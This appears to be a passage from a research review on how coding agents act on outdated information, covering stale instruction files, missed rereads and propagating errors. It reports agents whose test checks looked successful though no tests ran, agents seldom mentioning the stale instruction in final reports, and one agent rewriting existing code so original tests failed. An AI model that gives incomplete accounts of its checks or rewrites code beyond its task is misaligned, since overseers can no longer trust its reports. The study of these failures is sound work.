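Mehrotra and colleagues also studied when agents return to files in 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Agents in failed runs became less likely to reread relevant files as more text accumulated since the last reading, compared with successful runs and with their rereading of other files. The extra decline was 4.9% for each doubling of the amount of text. An agent might not reread a file because it still remembers it, has lost track of it, or is trying another approach, and they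 point out that the trace doesn't show which.

The researchers had no more success when they searched 72,562 traces for direct signs of outdated information. Agents repeated the same command and received the same output 77,164 times, but some repeats were deliberate, such as rerunning a test. After excluding other causes, the researchers were left with only 25 failed edits, and could not tell why those edits no longer matched the files.

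Controlled tasks in the same paper show that it is hard to tell from a mistake alone whether an agent noticed that information was missing. In one task, each answer depends on two earlier answers, and the researchers removed some of these from the prompt. GPT-5.6 gave a wrong number without mentioning that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 stated that an earlier answer was missing but continued anyway and made the same kind of error.

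Such errors can also spread. In one run of 64 steps, the agent made 19 errors when a needed answer was missing and 26 more by calculating correctly from its own earlier wrong answers. In the three-file example, copying the wrong report to the backup is an error of the second kind.

Roig read 900 traces by hand, from three models working on simulated tasks with files and databases. He found that agents often acted before checking, for example by guessing how a database was organised instead of inspecting it. This is useful because a trace reliably shows whether an agent checked something, though not whether it was certain of its guess or knew it was guessing.

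### Instructions that describe older code

An agent can also begin a session with false information about the project. Many software projects have a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which contains instructions for coding agents on how to test the code and where to find things. The agent software loads this file at the start of every session. If developers move a folder without updating the file, the agent starts with an outdated description and receives no notice of the change.

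Outdated instruction files appear to be common. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that found possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories (project folders with their history of changes). Mehtiyev and colleagues tested how agents respond to three real examples: a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, the old location of some code, and a procedure for adding code to a folder that had moved.

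Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed 22 bugs several times, with the outdated text left in place, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

| Instruction | Outdated text | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

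Agents used the outdated text when their task required the thing it described. Every bug fix in the first group ended with running the tests, but none of the tasks in the second group required the code at the old location. With the procedure, agents sometimes looked in the old folder even after the researchers had removed the outdated text, apparently because the project's structure made that location seem likely.

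The outdated test command could make a failed check look successful. The test program could not find the folder, ran no tests and returned an error. But the agents had added `tail` or `head` to the command to shorten its output, and the shell reported only whether this last part had worked, so it returned success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the bug fix ran no tests. This never happened in the 40 runs with the corrected command.

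This failure usually left evidence in the output, unlike a truly silent one. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the printed text showed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku sometimes discarded the error message, as the agent in the three-file example did.

Of the 133 runs in which an agent used an outdated path, 130 recovered by finding the correct one, typically within two commands. Agents fixed nearly all the bugs with every version of the instructions, so the false information mainly made extra work. The increase was clear only for Sonnet when the false information was about the test command, where the typical number of tool calls rose from 5.8 to 7.8. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

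No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same false information. Agents mentioned the outdated instruction in their final message in only 21 of the 133 runs. The traces also rarely showed where the error came from, since agents cited the instruction file before first using the outdated path in only two runs.

### Following a file that the code contradicts

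An agent soon discovers that an instruction is outdated if it refers to a missing folder, but other outdated instructions cause no error. Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects to study instructions of this second kind in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. In one project, the instruction file tells agents to report messages with `print`, while all the code uses a logging system. The projects cover 16 such conventions. Each is also tested in reverse, with the file calling for logging and the code using `print`, for example, so a model's general preference for one style could not explain the results.

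Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project. They followed the instruction file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Claude Code's messages suggest that it made these choices because it gave the file's instruction priority over the code, not because it had a false belief about the project. In 79 of 80 runs it correctly reported that the file and the code disagreed, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. Following the file can be reasonable, since a team might want new code to follow a different convention from old code. Codex CLI reported the conflict in only two runs, so its messages are much weaker evidence of what it had noticed.

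Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. The agents evidently could find the right convention in the code.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how models rank their sources. The agent software presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, which protects them from malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. The result fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because the added sentence specified which choice to make. A better test would present the same outdated text once as an instruction and once as an ordinary file that the agent opens, with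 no rule about which source to follow.
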